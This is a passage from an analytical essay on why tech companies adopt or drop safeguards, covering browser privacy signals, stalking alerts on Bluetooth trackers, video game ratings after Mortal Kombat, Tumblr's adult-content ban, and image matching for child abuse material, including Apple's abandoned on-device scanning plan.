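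The act requires browsers to offer a setting but does not require it to be on by default. Brave and DuckDuckGo send GPC automatically, which revives the 2012 dispute between advertisers and Microsoft over whether a default signal reflects a user's choice. The Do Not Track negotiators never agreed on this point, but Colorado's regulators have settled it in their rules. A signal that comes switched on in pre-installed software does not count as a user's choice, but choosing a product advertised as protecting privacy can.

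### Who enforces the safeguard and who sells advertising

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Their income from advertising | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Websites and advertising companies, voluntarily | Often their main income | Abandoned as a standard |
| Cookie blocking in Safari | Apple | Small beside its sales of devices and services | On by default |
| Cookie blocking in Firefox | Mozilla | Mostly indirect, through payments from Google for search | On by default |
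| Cookie blocking in Chrome | Google | Most of its revenue | Plan dropped |
| Global Privacy Control | Websites and advertising companies, under threat of penalties | Often their main income | Binding in about a dozen states, often ignored |

Safeguards lasted where the company that had to introduce them lost little by doing so. Google pays Apple and Mozilla large sums to make its search engine the default in their browsers. Blocking third-party cookies barely threatened that income, because search adverts depend mainly on what people type.

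The table simplifies Google's case. Removing cookies would have reduced what Google earned from adverts on other companies' sites, but it might have driven advertisers towards Google's search engine and YouTube. The CMA opened its investigation because it thought the safeguard could benefit Google. An advertising company may therefore delay a privacy protection because it would lose money, or because regulators suspect it would gain too much.

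Advertising income does not explain everything Apple and Microsoft did either. Microsoft sold adverts in 2012 and still switched Do Not Track on, perhaps because most of the cost would fall on others. Apple had little advertising income at stake in GPC, yet it waited six years and added the signal two months before a legal deadline. It may have thought that Safari's own blocking made a signal unnecessary. If Google limits its switch to places that require it, researchers can compare Chrome users on either side of a state border to see how much the signal's use depends on the law.

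## Stalking alerts on Bluetooth trackers

Privacy controls in phones and browsers protect the people who use them, but an alert that warns someone about a hidden Bluetooth tracker can make the tracker less useful to a buyer who hopes to follow a thief. Apple introduced these alerts with its AirTag in April 2021. Tile had been selling trackers without them for about eight years, so Apple entered the market late but was the first to ship the safeguard.

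### How strangers' phones locate a tag

A typical Bluetooth tag has no satellite positioning or internet connection. It only broadcasts a short code to nearby devices. If an airline sends a tagged suitcase to the wrong airport, a passing stranger's phone can pick up the code and send it, with the phone's location, to the company that runs the tag's network, without the stranger noticing. The owner can then find the suitcase on a map. Delano, Lowell and Prabhu (2026) point out in *DULT Threat Model* that an attacker can slip a tag into someone's belongings and follow that person in the same way.

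The more phones take part, the better this works for both purposes. People suing Apple allege that in much of the United States nobody is more than 100 yards from an Apple device, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss* (2024). An AirTag cost $29.

To warn a victim, a phone has to recognise the same tag in several places. But if a tag always broadcast the same code, anyone with a Bluetooth scanner could follow its owner. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from Apple and Google, compromises by having the tag change its code every 15 minutes while the owner is near and once a day otherwise. The digital rights group EFF worried that a daily change protects owners too little. Delano and colleagues cite a cryptographic method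 that could shorten the interval to a minute, although researchers still need to check how well it works with many tags at once.

### What Apple shipped and what it left out

The AirTag had two protections at launch. By default, an iPhone with up-to-date software showed an alert if an unknown AirTag was travelling with it without the tag's owner. For people without iPhones, an AirTag that had been away from its owner for a long time played a sound when it moved. Popular Science's *Apple AirTag has built-in anti-stalking tech* called the alert an industry first and expressed hope that everyone would rush to copy it.

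Android users had only the sound, which according to EFF started after three days and was easy to muffle or disable. It would never have gone off if the stalker was a partner who came home every night. iPhone alerts could also be slow. The plaintiffs allege that they originally took 72 hours, while a later academic study reports 8 to 24 hours. Both put the delay after Apple's changes at four to eight hours.

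In internal documents that emerged in the lawsuit, Apple acknowledged that the safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". According to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), the company also conceded that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before shipping. Apple reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports in the AirTag's first three years. Without a similar count for Tile, it is unclear which tag stalkers used more.

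Apple later made the AirTag's alert sound start sooner and play louder, and it released an Android app that could search for AirTags. Android users still had to suspect they were being tracked and start the search themselves until 2023, when Google built automatic AirTag detection into Android.

### Tile's manual scan and anti-theft mode

Tile added its first protection against stalking, Scan and Secure, in March 2022, 11 months after the AirTag's launch. AppleInsider's *Nine years after launch, Tile adds anti-stalking features* noted that the feature sent no automatic alerts and that the tags made no warning sound. A victim had to know about Tile, install its app and start a scan. Erica Olsen of the National Network to End Domestic Violence saw some value in manual scanning, because someone preparing to leave an abusive partner could choose a safe moment to check. That is a good reason to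 offer a manual scan, but the scan doesn't help people who don't suspect they are being tracked.

More than three years later, *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) found that the scan still lasted about ten minutes and still stopped if the user left the screen.

In February 2023 Tile introduced an anti-theft mode that hid a tag from scans for unwanted trackers. Owners who wanted it had to prove their identity with an official document and agree to a $1 million penalty if convicted of using the tag for stalking. Tile was relying on these conditions to deter stalkers instead of helping victims detect tags. But a victim who cannot detect a tag has nothing to take to the police, and Tile's identity records are useful only once somebody knows to ask for them.

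### Warning a victim also warns a thief

Apple and Tile faced the same conflict, because an alert that warns a stalking victim can also warn a thief. If a thief rides away on a bicycle with a tag under the saddle, the thief's phone detects an unknown tag that is moving with it and is far from its owner, just as a stalking victim's phone would. EFF argues that a tag that can secretly follow a thief is also a perfect tool for stalking, and that manufacturers should put people before property. Apple avoids advertising the AirTag as an anti-theft device, whereas Tile promoted that use.

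Stalking alerts may hurt owners' chances of recovering stolen goods less than it seems. *Can't Keep Them Away* (Turk, Hutchings and Beresford) cites research showing that thieves often get rid of stolen goods within an hour, so an alert that takes four hours would often come too late to warn them.

The buyer chooses which tracker to get, but the stalking victim bears the harm. In the California case, John Kirkman found an AirTag taped inside his car's rear bumper after his estranged wife turned up at his new home. His daughter had received an alert earlier but did not know what it meant. Another plaintiff, Àine O'Neill, received alerts for more than a month, never found the tag, and left Los Angeles for Ireland. The judge had to treat these allegations as true at that stage.

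Some buyers would prefer a tag without the safeguard. MacRumors reports that eBay sellers have offered AirTags modified to be silent. Mendes (2026) reports in *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns* that the accessory maker ElevationLab withdrew its AirTag Silencer in October 2026 after intense criticism. Nobody knows how many of these buyers are stalkers and how many want to hide a tag from thieves.

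Reducing false alarms creates another gap. In *Detecting Malicious Trackers*, Schneier (2024) asked whether his phone would warn him about a tag carried by a friend walking beside him. Under the Apple and Google draft it should not, because a tag signals when its owner is near and phones then suppress the alert. But Delano and colleagues observe that this also suppresses alerts about the tag of an abusive partner who lives with the victim. Such a partner may also know the victim's passcode. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) describes a lawsuit over alerts that someone turned off using the victim's passcode.

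### Tests of detection

Before Apple and Google introduced their shared alerts, Turk and colleagues compared how loud four tags were in the open, in a coat pocket and in a bag. The background noise was 34 decibels (dB).

| Tag | Phones that scan automatically | Time before an alert | Loudness in the open | Loudness in a bag, from 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple AirTag | iPhones | 4–8 hours | 86 dB | 40 dB |
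| Samsung SmartTag | Samsung Galaxy phones | 4 hours | 89 dB | 68 dB |
| Tile Sticker | None | No alert | 92 dB | 61 dB |
| Chipolo One | iPhones | 4–8 hours | 96 dB | 65 dB |

An AirTag in a bag measured 37 dB from five metres away, barely above the background noise. Samsung's scan was also off by default, so Galaxy owners had to install an app and find the setting.

The researchers measured loudness themselves but took the AirTag's alert time from a press report. They compared that time with the detection time of AirGuard, an independent Android app that took about 30 minutes to detect a tag and found some that Apple's system missed. Much of Apple's delay was therefore deliberate, and according to Turk and colleagues, iPhones often identified an unwanted tag hours before warning anyone, because Apple waited until the person got home or many hours had passed. This slightly reduced false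 alarms, but it could let a stalker learn where the victim lived.

Better detection would help only people who use it. In earlier work, the same researchers found that hardly anyone used the anti-stalking features, even when they knew someone might be tracking them and had an incentive to avoid being tracked. This is a strong argument for building alerts into the phone and switching them on by default.

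### Lawsuits and a shared standard

Journalists began reporting AirTag stalking in 2021, and some tested the tags on willing colleagues and relatives. In December 2022, two women sued Apple in California, and the case grew to 38 plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' lawyer said roughly half of the proposed class had Android phones, according to Courthouse News. Insurance Journal reported that Tile faced similar allegations over tags connected to Amazon's network.

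Apple argued that people who misused the AirTag were at fault, and cited a case in which a court had not held it liable for a driver distracted by an iPhone. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that the harm from stalking was directly related to the AirTag's stated purpose, the Los Angeles Times reported. In March 2024 he let three plaintiffs pursue negligence and product liability claims, but he called it a close question and said Apple might still prove to have had no legal duty to do more.

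In March 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to let the case proceed as a class action (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple*, 2026), because state laws and the facts of each stalking case differed. More than 30 people then sued individually. In September, a woman who says she never received a warning also sued, according to AppleInsider's *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (2026). The litigation has exposed Apple to claims that its safeguards, the first of their kind, were inadequate, but it has not set a regulatory baseline.

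Apple and Google published the first version of their draft standard in May 2023, five months after the California suit began. Under the current version, a small tag must broadcast in a format that any phone can recognise, and victims must be able to make it play a sound and to disable it. The company that runs the network must also keep the owner's contact details. Someone who finds the tag can see part of them, such as the last four digits of a phone number.

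Alerts based on this work reached iPhones and Android phones in May 2024. The companies also took the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)* set a July 2025 deadline for submitting a formal protocol. By April 2026, the IETF's drafts on what tags must do and how phones should detect them had expired, and only the threat analysis was active. In August, Delano and colleagues wrote that detection was still left to individual manufacturers and phone platforms.

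Patents may have made rivals warier of the standard. EFF criticised Apple for declaring that it held patents covering the technology, which could let it charge competitors for adding the same protection. Google, Samsung and Mozilla made no such declarations. Apple's declaration does not mean that it will demand payment.

### Which makers comply

| Maker | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|
| Apple | Wrote the draft with Google; both phone systems detect AirTags |
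| Google | Wrote the draft with Apple; built the alerts into Android |
| Chipolo, Pebblebee, eufy, Motorola, Jio | Promised in May 2024 that future tags would be compatible |
| Samsung, Amazon | Have a network number in the June 2026 draft, which does not prove that their tags comply |
| Tile | Expressed support in 2023, but has no network number; in 2025 victims still needed its app |

Older and modified tags also leave gaps in the alerts, as do trackers that use satellite positioning and a mobile connection, which may not send any Bluetooth signal. Delano and colleagues rate 14 threats to the planned protocol and list mitigations for all except an attacker exploiting differences between tracker networks. A stalker who learns that AirTags trigger alerts can buy a different tracker. This is the most harmful form of diversion because the customers most likely to switch are the ones the safeguard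 is meant to stop.

The IETF group plans to detect tags that break the rules and exclude them from finding networks. This could work on a small manufacturer that depends on Apple's or Google's network, but it would be harder to impose on a company that runs its own network.

### Whether alerts cost Apple customers

The only sales evidence concerns Tile, and it suggests that Tile did not profit from its weaker protections. AppleInsider reported that Life360, which bought Tile in 2021, told shareholders that Tile's sales had fallen and blamed the furore over stalking that followed the AirTag's launch. If Life360 was right, the scandal hurt Tile, perhaps because the public came to distrust all trackers. But Life360 had a reason to prefer this explanation to the obvious alternative, that Apple had started selling a competing tag with a far larger network.

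Apple does not publish separate sales figures for AirTags, but it has since released a second generation, so the alerts evidently did not ruin the product. Some buyers may still have chosen Tile to catch thieves, but the size of Apple's network probably mattered more to most people. A small tag maker could not count on having such a large network.

### Apple's example or control of the phones

Apple's AirTag influenced the standard. Under the draft, tags with motion detectors wait a random 8 to 24 hours before sounding when moved, which matches the AirTag's revised timing. The minimum loudness of 60 phons (60 dB for a medium-pitched tone) is the same as the volume Apple advertised for the AirTag, which was the quietest of the four tags tested in the open. Copying the first company's safeguard can therefore spread its weaknesses too.

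Apple's example alone does not explain the timing or reach of the alerts. Tile, the longest-established competitor, responded with a much weaker tool and then let owners hide their trackers from it. Google added automatic detection 27 months after the AirTag's launch, following years of press reports and a lawsuit. Apple and Google's shared alerts took 37 months. Public harm probably did more than Apple's launch to bring the two companies together, although nobody can observe what they would have done without that harm.

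Once Apple and Google agreed, they could put alerts on almost every smartphone without waiting for a law or for victims to install anything. They also had leverage over manufacturers that wanted to use their finding networks. Tile had its own network, so it could more easily stay out. The alerts are at best a partial industry norm if the test is how many rivals chose to follow, because some of the smaller makers were adapting to the phones their tags depend on.

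Google's decision to delay its finding network is harder to attribute to pressure from a gatekeeper. In July 2023 it postponed the launch so that Apple could first add protections to iPhones, and the network opened only in April 2024. Google gave up months of competition with the AirTag, but it also avoided a launch that could have repeated Apple's scandal.

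## Content rules on game consoles and app stores

Apple and Google could put stalking alerts on most smartphones because they control the phones' operating systems. Companies with this kind of control can also decide what other companies' products may contain. In 1993 Nintendo made the publisher of the fighting game Mortal Kombat remove the blood from the Nintendo version, while its rival Sega let players switch the blood on. In 2018 Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its app store over child abuse images. Tumblr then banned most adult content, which Twitter and Reddit continued to allow.

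### Two versions of Mortal Kombat

Mortal Kombat reached arcades in 1992. Its fighters were digitised images of real actors, and the winner could kill an opponent by tearing out his heart. Acclaim Entertainment released the home console versions on 13 September 1993.

Nintendo had screened games since 1985. Its consoles and cartridges contained a security chip that let Nintendo approve every game, including those from about 70 outside publishers. Nintendo executive Howard Lincoln testified at a Senate hearing that the company's rules prohibited gratuitous violence and graphic death, according to the edited transcript in *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (Maher, 2021). Maher adds that the chip also guaranteed Nintendo a royalty on each game, so protecting children was not its only purpose.

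Under these rules, Acclaim had to replace the blood with grey sweat and tone down the goriest killings. The version for Sega's Genesis console also started without blood, but players could restore it by entering a widely published button code. Sega's own ratings council, set up in June 1993, rated this version MA-13, for players aged 13 and over. It gave a stricter MA-17 rating to a later version that showed the blood without a code.

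Most accounts agree that Sega's version sold far better, but the evidence for how much better is weak.

| Source | Reported sales | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Kalinske, then president of Sega of America | "I think" Sega's version outsold Nintendo's five to one | A competitor's memory, 26 years later |
| Syfy | Five to one; over a million cartridges of all versions in the first month | A retrospective article that repeats the ratio |
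| Nintendo Life's *How Mortal Kombat Led to the Birth of E3 and the ESRB* | Nintendo's versions sold well, but Sega's were far ahead in shops | A book extract, with no ratio |
| Later sales lists | 4.33 million Genesis copies, out of about 6.5 million on consoles that plug into a television and Sega's handheld | Precise, but compiled from separate reports |

Kalinske's estimate comes from *Prologue and Part 1* (Harris, 2019), the start of an oral history that the games industry's ratings board commissioned. In the same history, Lincoln recalls that Nintendo "got our clocks cleaned", and his colleague Don James says nobody bought Nintendo's version of Mortal Kombat. James was exaggerating, because it was the best-selling Super Nintendo game in the United States that year. Lincoln and Kalinske also remember the replacement blood as green.

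The sales lists leave about 2.2 million copies to divide between the Super Nintendo and Sega's smaller consoles. If all of them were for the Super Nintendo, the Genesis version outsold the Super Nintendo version two to one. A five-to-one ratio would require Super Nintendo sales of about 870,000, which is possible but unconfirmed.

Differences other than the missing blood may also have helped the Genesis version outsell the Super Nintendo one. Reviewers found the Genesis controls more responsive, although they preferred the Super Nintendo's graphics and sound. Sega also told the Senate that the average Genesis user was almost 19, and older players may have wanted a gorier game. Nintendo allowed the blood in Mortal Kombat II in 1994, and the Super Nintendo version outsold the Genesis one that year. This reversal suggests that the content rule caused much of the earlier gap, though the relative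 quality of the two versions may also have changed with the new game.

Acclaim probably lost less than Nintendo. If a boy who owned both consoles bought the Genesis cartridge, Acclaim still made a sale, but Nintendo lost its royalty. A boy with only a Super Nintendo would have needed a new console to see the blood, which limited how many sales shifted to Sega. Maher's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* mentions a report from around the start of 1994 that put Sega slightly ahead of Nintendo in overall market share for the first time. But Sega had been catching up for two years, so Mortal Kombat may have contributed little to its lead.

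### The Senate hearings and the shared rating

On 9 December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl questioned Nintendo and Sega about violent games. Nintendo's Howard Lincoln testified that the company had cleaned up Mortal Kombat knowing it would lose money, and that thousands of young players had complained. Lieberman told him that Nintendo had been "a damn sight better than the competition". So Nintendo lost sales because of its rule but gained some political goodwill.

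Lincoln also promised that Night Trap, a Sega game in which hooded attackers stalk young women, would never appear on a Nintendo system. Maher points out that Nintendo gave up nothing at the time by promising this, because the game came on a CD and Nintendo had no CD drive. Sega's representative, Bill White, said the game was meant for adults and had been rated MA-17. Lincoln objected that Sega had rated it only after people complained, and that any child could still buy it in a toy shop. White then showed the senators a tape of violent Nintendo games, which carried no age rating.

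Sega introduced age ratings first, but Nintendo would not copy a system created by its main competitor. Before the Senate hearing, Sega's Kalinske wrote to Nintendo's American president and unsuccessfully urged him to adopt Sega's ratings or something similar. Nintendo accepted the idea of an industry-wide rating only on the day of the hearing, where Senator Kohl warned the companies, "if you don't do something about it, we will".

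Lieberman followed up on 3 February 1994 with a bill to create a five-member ratings commission chosen by the president. Harris (2019) reports in *Part 2* that seven companies were by then working on their own rating system, and that Walmart had agreed to stock only rated games. The bill's sponsors said they would drop it if the industry solved the problem itself. Sega stopped selling Night Trap, which had never sold well, but kept selling the far more profitable Mortal Kombat.

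The companies created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which opened in September 1994. Harris (2019), in *Part 3*, explains that Nintendo would not accept Sega's rating system, so the industry built a new one. The companies still chose Arthur Pober, the educational psychologist who had run Sega's system, to run the new one. A rival may therefore accept a safeguard more readily if the first mover gives up ownership of it.

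Under the new system, a publisher sent the board a tape of 30 to 40 minutes that included the game's most extreme scenes. Three reviewers with no ties to the industry then chose one of five age categories, from "Early Childhood" to "Adults Only". Publishers could appeal, and a final check before release tested whether the tape had represented the game fairly.

Console makers could require every publisher to get its games rated by refusing to license unrated ones. Sony did so when it entered the market with the PlayStation, according to *Part 4* (Harris, 2020). No company had that control over personal computer games. The PC software industry's association set up a competing system in which publishers rated their own games by questionnaire, and computer games moved to the ESRB's ratings only by the end of the decade.

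No American law required age ratings, but they became an industry norm when the companies agreed to a shared system under an explicit threat of legislation. Sega's example had not been enough to persuade Nintendo, but it made a rating system easier to design and gave the industry an experienced person to run it.

### How a label replaced a ban

Before the shared rating, parents had little besides Nintendo's reputation for family games to help them judge what it sold. If Nintendo had sold one very gory game, they might have become suspicious of all its others. A rating on each box let parents tell the games apart, so Nintendo could sell Mortal Kombat II to older players without implying that it was suitable for a seven-year-old.

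Ed Boon, who helped create Mortal Kombat, gives much the same explanation in GoNintendo's *Ed Boon on the censorship of Mortal Kombat on the SNES*. He says Nintendo felt obliged to keep such a violent game away from its many young players until a rating could show it was meant for older players.

The dates complicate Boon's account slightly. Mortal Kombat II went on sale on 9 September 1994. By Harris's account, the ESRB opened a week later, so the first buyers could not have seen one of its ratings. Nintendo must have approved the blood expecting ratings to follow. It also had a commercial reason to change its mind, having lost so many sales to Sega. Kotaku Australia adds that Lincoln remembered criticism from parents, some of whom accused Nintendo of setting itself up as a censor. Ratings made it easier for Nintendo to drop its rule, but it may have wanted to do so anyway.

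A shared rating also reduced the commercial risk of selling violent games, because every console maker would sell them under the same labels. Sony executive Riley Russell told Harris that the company wanted "edgier adult type content" on the PlayStation, partly because it believed that pornography had helped VHS defeat Sony's Betamax video format. Ratings let Sony offer such content while reassuring families.

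Lincoln had warned the Senate that ratings alone might lead to "open season on more violent games". The industry adopted Sega's approach of rating games to inform parents, and Nintendo dropped its stricter safeguard, allowing the blood and other violence it had previously removed from the game. Which approach protected children better depends largely on whether shops and parents acted on the ratings.

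### Whether shops enforced the ratings

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, tested shops by sending in children aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to try to buy games rated M (for players aged 17 and over).

| Survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Six years after the board opened, its ratings did little to stop children from buying violent games. Enforcement then improved greatly, although no law required it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, ruling that games are protected speech.

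Part of the improvement may come from a change in the shops surveyed. In 2005–06, children could buy the games in 63% of attempts at local and regional shops but only 35% at national ones. The 2012 survey covered national and regional chains, so it may have missed the independent shops where enforcement was weakest. Still, the share of attempts that succeeded in 2012 was less than half the earlier figure for national shops.

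Shops were stricter about games than about other entertainment. In the 2012 survey, the FTC found that Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold films with the same age restriction to 51% of the children who tried to buy them. Political attention to games may explain the difference. A retailers' trade group credited its industry's investment in enforcement, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*.

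These surveys covered games sold in shops, not downloads. They also did not measure how many children played M-rated games that a parent or older brother had bought, so a fall in sales to children does not necessarily mean an equal fall in exposure.

### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Apple removed Tumblr's iPhone app from its store on 16 November 2018. Tumblr explained that an audit had found child sexual abuse images that were missing from the industry database it used to screen uploads. On 3 December, Tumblr announced that from 17 December it would ban most photos and videos showing genitals, sex acts or "female-presenting nipples". Written erotica and nudity in art would still be allowed. Apple restored the app before the ban took effect.

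Apple objected to illegal images, but the ban also covered a great deal of legal material. Removing all of it reduced the risk that abuse images would go unnoticed among other explicit posts, but Tumblr may have had commercial motives too. A former Tumblr engineer told Vox that the company had been planning a ban for months because its owner, Verizon, wanted to sell more adverts. If so, Apple's action probably hastened the ban rather than causing it.

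The web measurement company SimilarWeb estimated that Tumblr's website had 521 million visits in December 2018, 437 million in January and 370 million in February. Monthly visits fell by 29% from December to February, but February is three days shorter. Visits per day fell by about 21%, from 16.8 million to 13.2 million.

December is also a poor baseline for measuring the later fall. The ban was in force for the second half of the month, which would make the fall look too small, but many people may have visited to protest or save their blogs before the deadline, which would make it look too large. The figures are estimates of web visits and do not cover use of the app.

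Several other things could have reduced traffic. Tumblr's automated filter wrongly flagged many innocent pictures, which annoyed people who had never posted anything explicit. Some users left because their friends did. Tumblr had also been struggling for years. Yahoo bought it for $1.1 billion in 2013 and wrote off $712 million in 2016, two years before the ban. In 2019, Verizon sold it to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, for a reported price of less than $3 million. The ban may have lowered the price further, but Tumblr had already lost most of its value by then.

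Artists and writers announced that they were moving to Twitter, the older art and games site Newgrounds, and Pillowfort, a small site similar to Tumblr. It is unclear from these announcements how many users moved. Twitter's monthly users rose from 321 million to 330 million in the first quarter of 2019, but those totals don't show how many of the added users came from Tumblr.

In 2022 Tumblr introduced labels for mature posts and then allowed nudity again, though not explicit sex. Labels also accompanied Nintendo's move away from a stricter rule.

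### What gatekeepers can and cannot control

A gatekeeper can make other companies change their products, while an ordinary competitor can set an example by changing its own. Nintendo made Acclaim change a game before it went on sale, which it could do because Acclaim needed its approval. Apple acted after publication by removing Tumblr, which was already popular, from its app store. New iPhone users then could not install the app, and existing users could not get updates. A company that depends on its iPhone app has to take the threat of removal seriously even if no court has found that it broke the law.

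How well a platform owner can enforce its content rules depends on what customers can do instead. Nintendo insisted on a bloodless Mortal Kombat, but the game was also available on a competing console, and many players evidently preferred that version. Apple risked much less than Nintendo when it removed Tumblr, because few people would replace an iPhone to get one blogging app.

Gatekeepers do not always apply their rules evenly. In 2010 Apple removed thousands of sexual apps but kept those of Playboy and Sports Illustrated. Its marketing chief, Phil Schiller, told The New York Times that Apple treated Sports Illustrated differently because it was a well-known company whose material was already widely available. In 2022 Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, complained that Twitter and Reddit remained in Apple's store despite hosting large amounts of pornography, and guessed that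 Apple considered them too big to block. Apple's treatment of the chatbot Grok in 2026 again raised the question of whether it enforces its rules evenly. Uneven enforcement can put smaller services at a disadvantage by making them adopt safeguards that their largest competitors do without.

The Mortal Kombat and Tumblr cases are memorable partly because the losses seemed so large, and they can't show how often restrictions drive customers away. Nintendo told the Senate that it had applied its content rules to more than 1,200 games, most of which few people discuss today. Facebook and Instagram banned most nudity long before Tumblr did and still grew enormously.

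A gatekeeper's rules also apply only to its own system. The makers of Doom, a shooting game at least as violent as Mortal Kombat, put its first episode online about eight hours after the 1993 hearing ended. They didn't need a console maker's permission because the game ran on personal computers. While Tumblr's iPhone app was missing from the store, people could still see the same posts on Tumblr's website using the phone's browser.

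Apple's own rules send some users to the web. They have allowed apps based on web services to show occasional adult posts if the posts are hidden by default and users turn them on through the service's website. This makes children less likely to see such posts by accident, but anyone who opens the website directly avoids the store's content rules and any age checks the store carries out.

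## Image scanning and age checks for protecting children

Tumblr screened uploads against an industry database of known abuse images. This kind of screening is one of the most widely copied safeguards in technology, and Microsoft began giving away technology for it in 2009. Apple tried to build a more private version but abandoned it after strong opposition. Age checks have spread more recently, and there is some evidence of how they affect a company's traffic.

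### How companies recognise known images

In image matching, a company calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, for each uploaded picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The computer does not need to understand what the picture shows. An ordinary file fingerprint cannot match altered copies, because it changes completely if somebody crops the picture or saves it at lower quality.

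PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid, can match a picture to a known image despite small changes. It shrinks the picture to a standard size, turns it black and white, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each square. This produces a list of numbers, called a fingerprint. A resized copy has a slightly different fingerprint, and the software reports a match if the two are close enough. It misses new photographs of abuse because their fingerprints are not yet in the database.

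Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of online child abuse, and let other companies use it for free. Facebook adopted it in 2011 and Twitter in 2013. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the shared list. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million fingerprints, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

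American law requires companies to report abuse material they become aware of but not to search for it, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains. Matching images against known abuse material therefore became the norm among the largest American services without being legally required, although Britain's online safety rules have called for it on some services since 2025.

PhotoDNA spread so widely partly because the software was free and users saw no difference in the product. Companies still had to pay people to review matches and write reports. But few lawful customers would leave a photo service because it searched for images of child abuse, and a company that hosted such images risked losing advertisers or its place in an app store. In the terms of the video-app example, *c* and *d* were small and *pL* was large.

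Matching also works well because the same pictures circulate for years. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over two decades. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, only 48% were unique.

### What the report counts measure

NCMEC's figures for 2023 show enormous differences between companies.

| Service | Reports to NCMEC in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 17.8 million |
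| Instagram | 11.4 million |
| Google | 1.5 million |
| WhatsApp | 1.4 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million |
| TikTok | 0.6 million |
| Apple | 267 |

Google and Meta found more abuse material than Apple because they searched far more of what people uploaded. Apple's tiny figure therefore doesn't show that its customers stored less of it. Ranking companies by number of reports would make those that search the most look the most dangerous.

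Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, but the drop is weak evidence that abuse became rarer. NCMEC began letting companies combine reports about the same viral image, and Meta began encrypting private Messenger conversations by default, which stopped it from scanning them on its servers. Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that eight of them accounted for 81% of the total.

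More reports don't necessarily help the police either. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 after finding suspected abuse images in AI training data, but those reports contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. NCMEC also named 12 companies, including Amazon's AI services, Zoom and X.AI, for which over half of reports had too little information to tell where the offence took place. Three of the 12 improved significantly in early 2026.

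### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other large companies already checked photos on their own servers. Apple designed a five-step system to do the matching without looking through everyone's pictures.

1. Apple would put an encrypted list of fingerprints on every phone. Each one had to appear in the lists of at least two child-safety organisations under different governments.
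2. The phone would calculate a fingerprint for each photo on its way to iCloud and compare it with the list. Neither the phone nor its owner would learn the result.
3. The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo, containing the result and a low-quality copy.
4. Apple would be unable to open any matching vouchers until an account had about 30 of them.
5. An Apple employee would then look at the copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

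The threshold of 30 matches protected users from being flagged by chance. Apple cautiously assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match by mistake. Someone with 20,000 photos would then have about a 2% chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Anyone could avoid the scan by switching off iCloud Photos.

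Child-safety organisations welcomed the plan, but more than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop it. Their main objection was that the system could be put to other uses. The phone would compare image fingerprints, which don't reveal what the original pictures showed, so the same software could search for a protest leaflet as easily as an abuse image. Apple promised to refuse any government that asked for this. Critics answered that a government could require it by law, and that Apple could no longer say it lacked the technical means to comply.

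Two Princeton researchers, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, had built a similar system and warned that it was dangerous for this reason. Programmers also extracted Apple's fingerprinting software from existing iPhones and, within hours, produced two different images with the same fingerprint. In theory, someone could send a victim harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. Apple replied that the extracted software was not the final version and that a second check on its servers, followed by human review, would catch such images.

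Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had been abandoned. The same day, Apple announced an option to encrypt iCloud photos and backups so that the company could not read them. It kept a more limited protection, which blurs nude pictures in children's messages without reporting anyone.

The privacy groups saw encryption as the safeguard and scanning as the danger, but many child-safety groups thought encryption was the danger. Encryption protects a journalist's photos from hackers and governments, and it would also prevent Apple from finding a collection of abuse images. In 2023 the campaign group Heat Initiative pressed Apple to resume its scanning plan. Apple refused, arguing much as its critics had that searching for one kind of content opens the way to searching for others.

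Later events gave each side some support. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, and Apple withdrew the encryption option from British users. The order concerned encryption rather than scanning, but it showed that a democratic government would make the kind of demand the critics feared. Supporters of scanning can point out that people whose childhood abuse was photographed still receive notices that police have found the pictures in another offender's collection.

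Some victims have sued Apple. A case filed in California in December 2024 seeks more than $1.2 billion in damages for a potential group of 2,680 victims. The plaintiffs argue that Apple designed a way to find images of child sexual abuse and then failed to use it. West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026. A company that proposes a safeguard and then abandons it can thus give plaintiffs more evidence than a company that never proposed one. If such cases succeed, they may encourage companies to scan, or companies may wait to announce a protection until they are sure of keeping it.

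### Instagram's Teen Accounts

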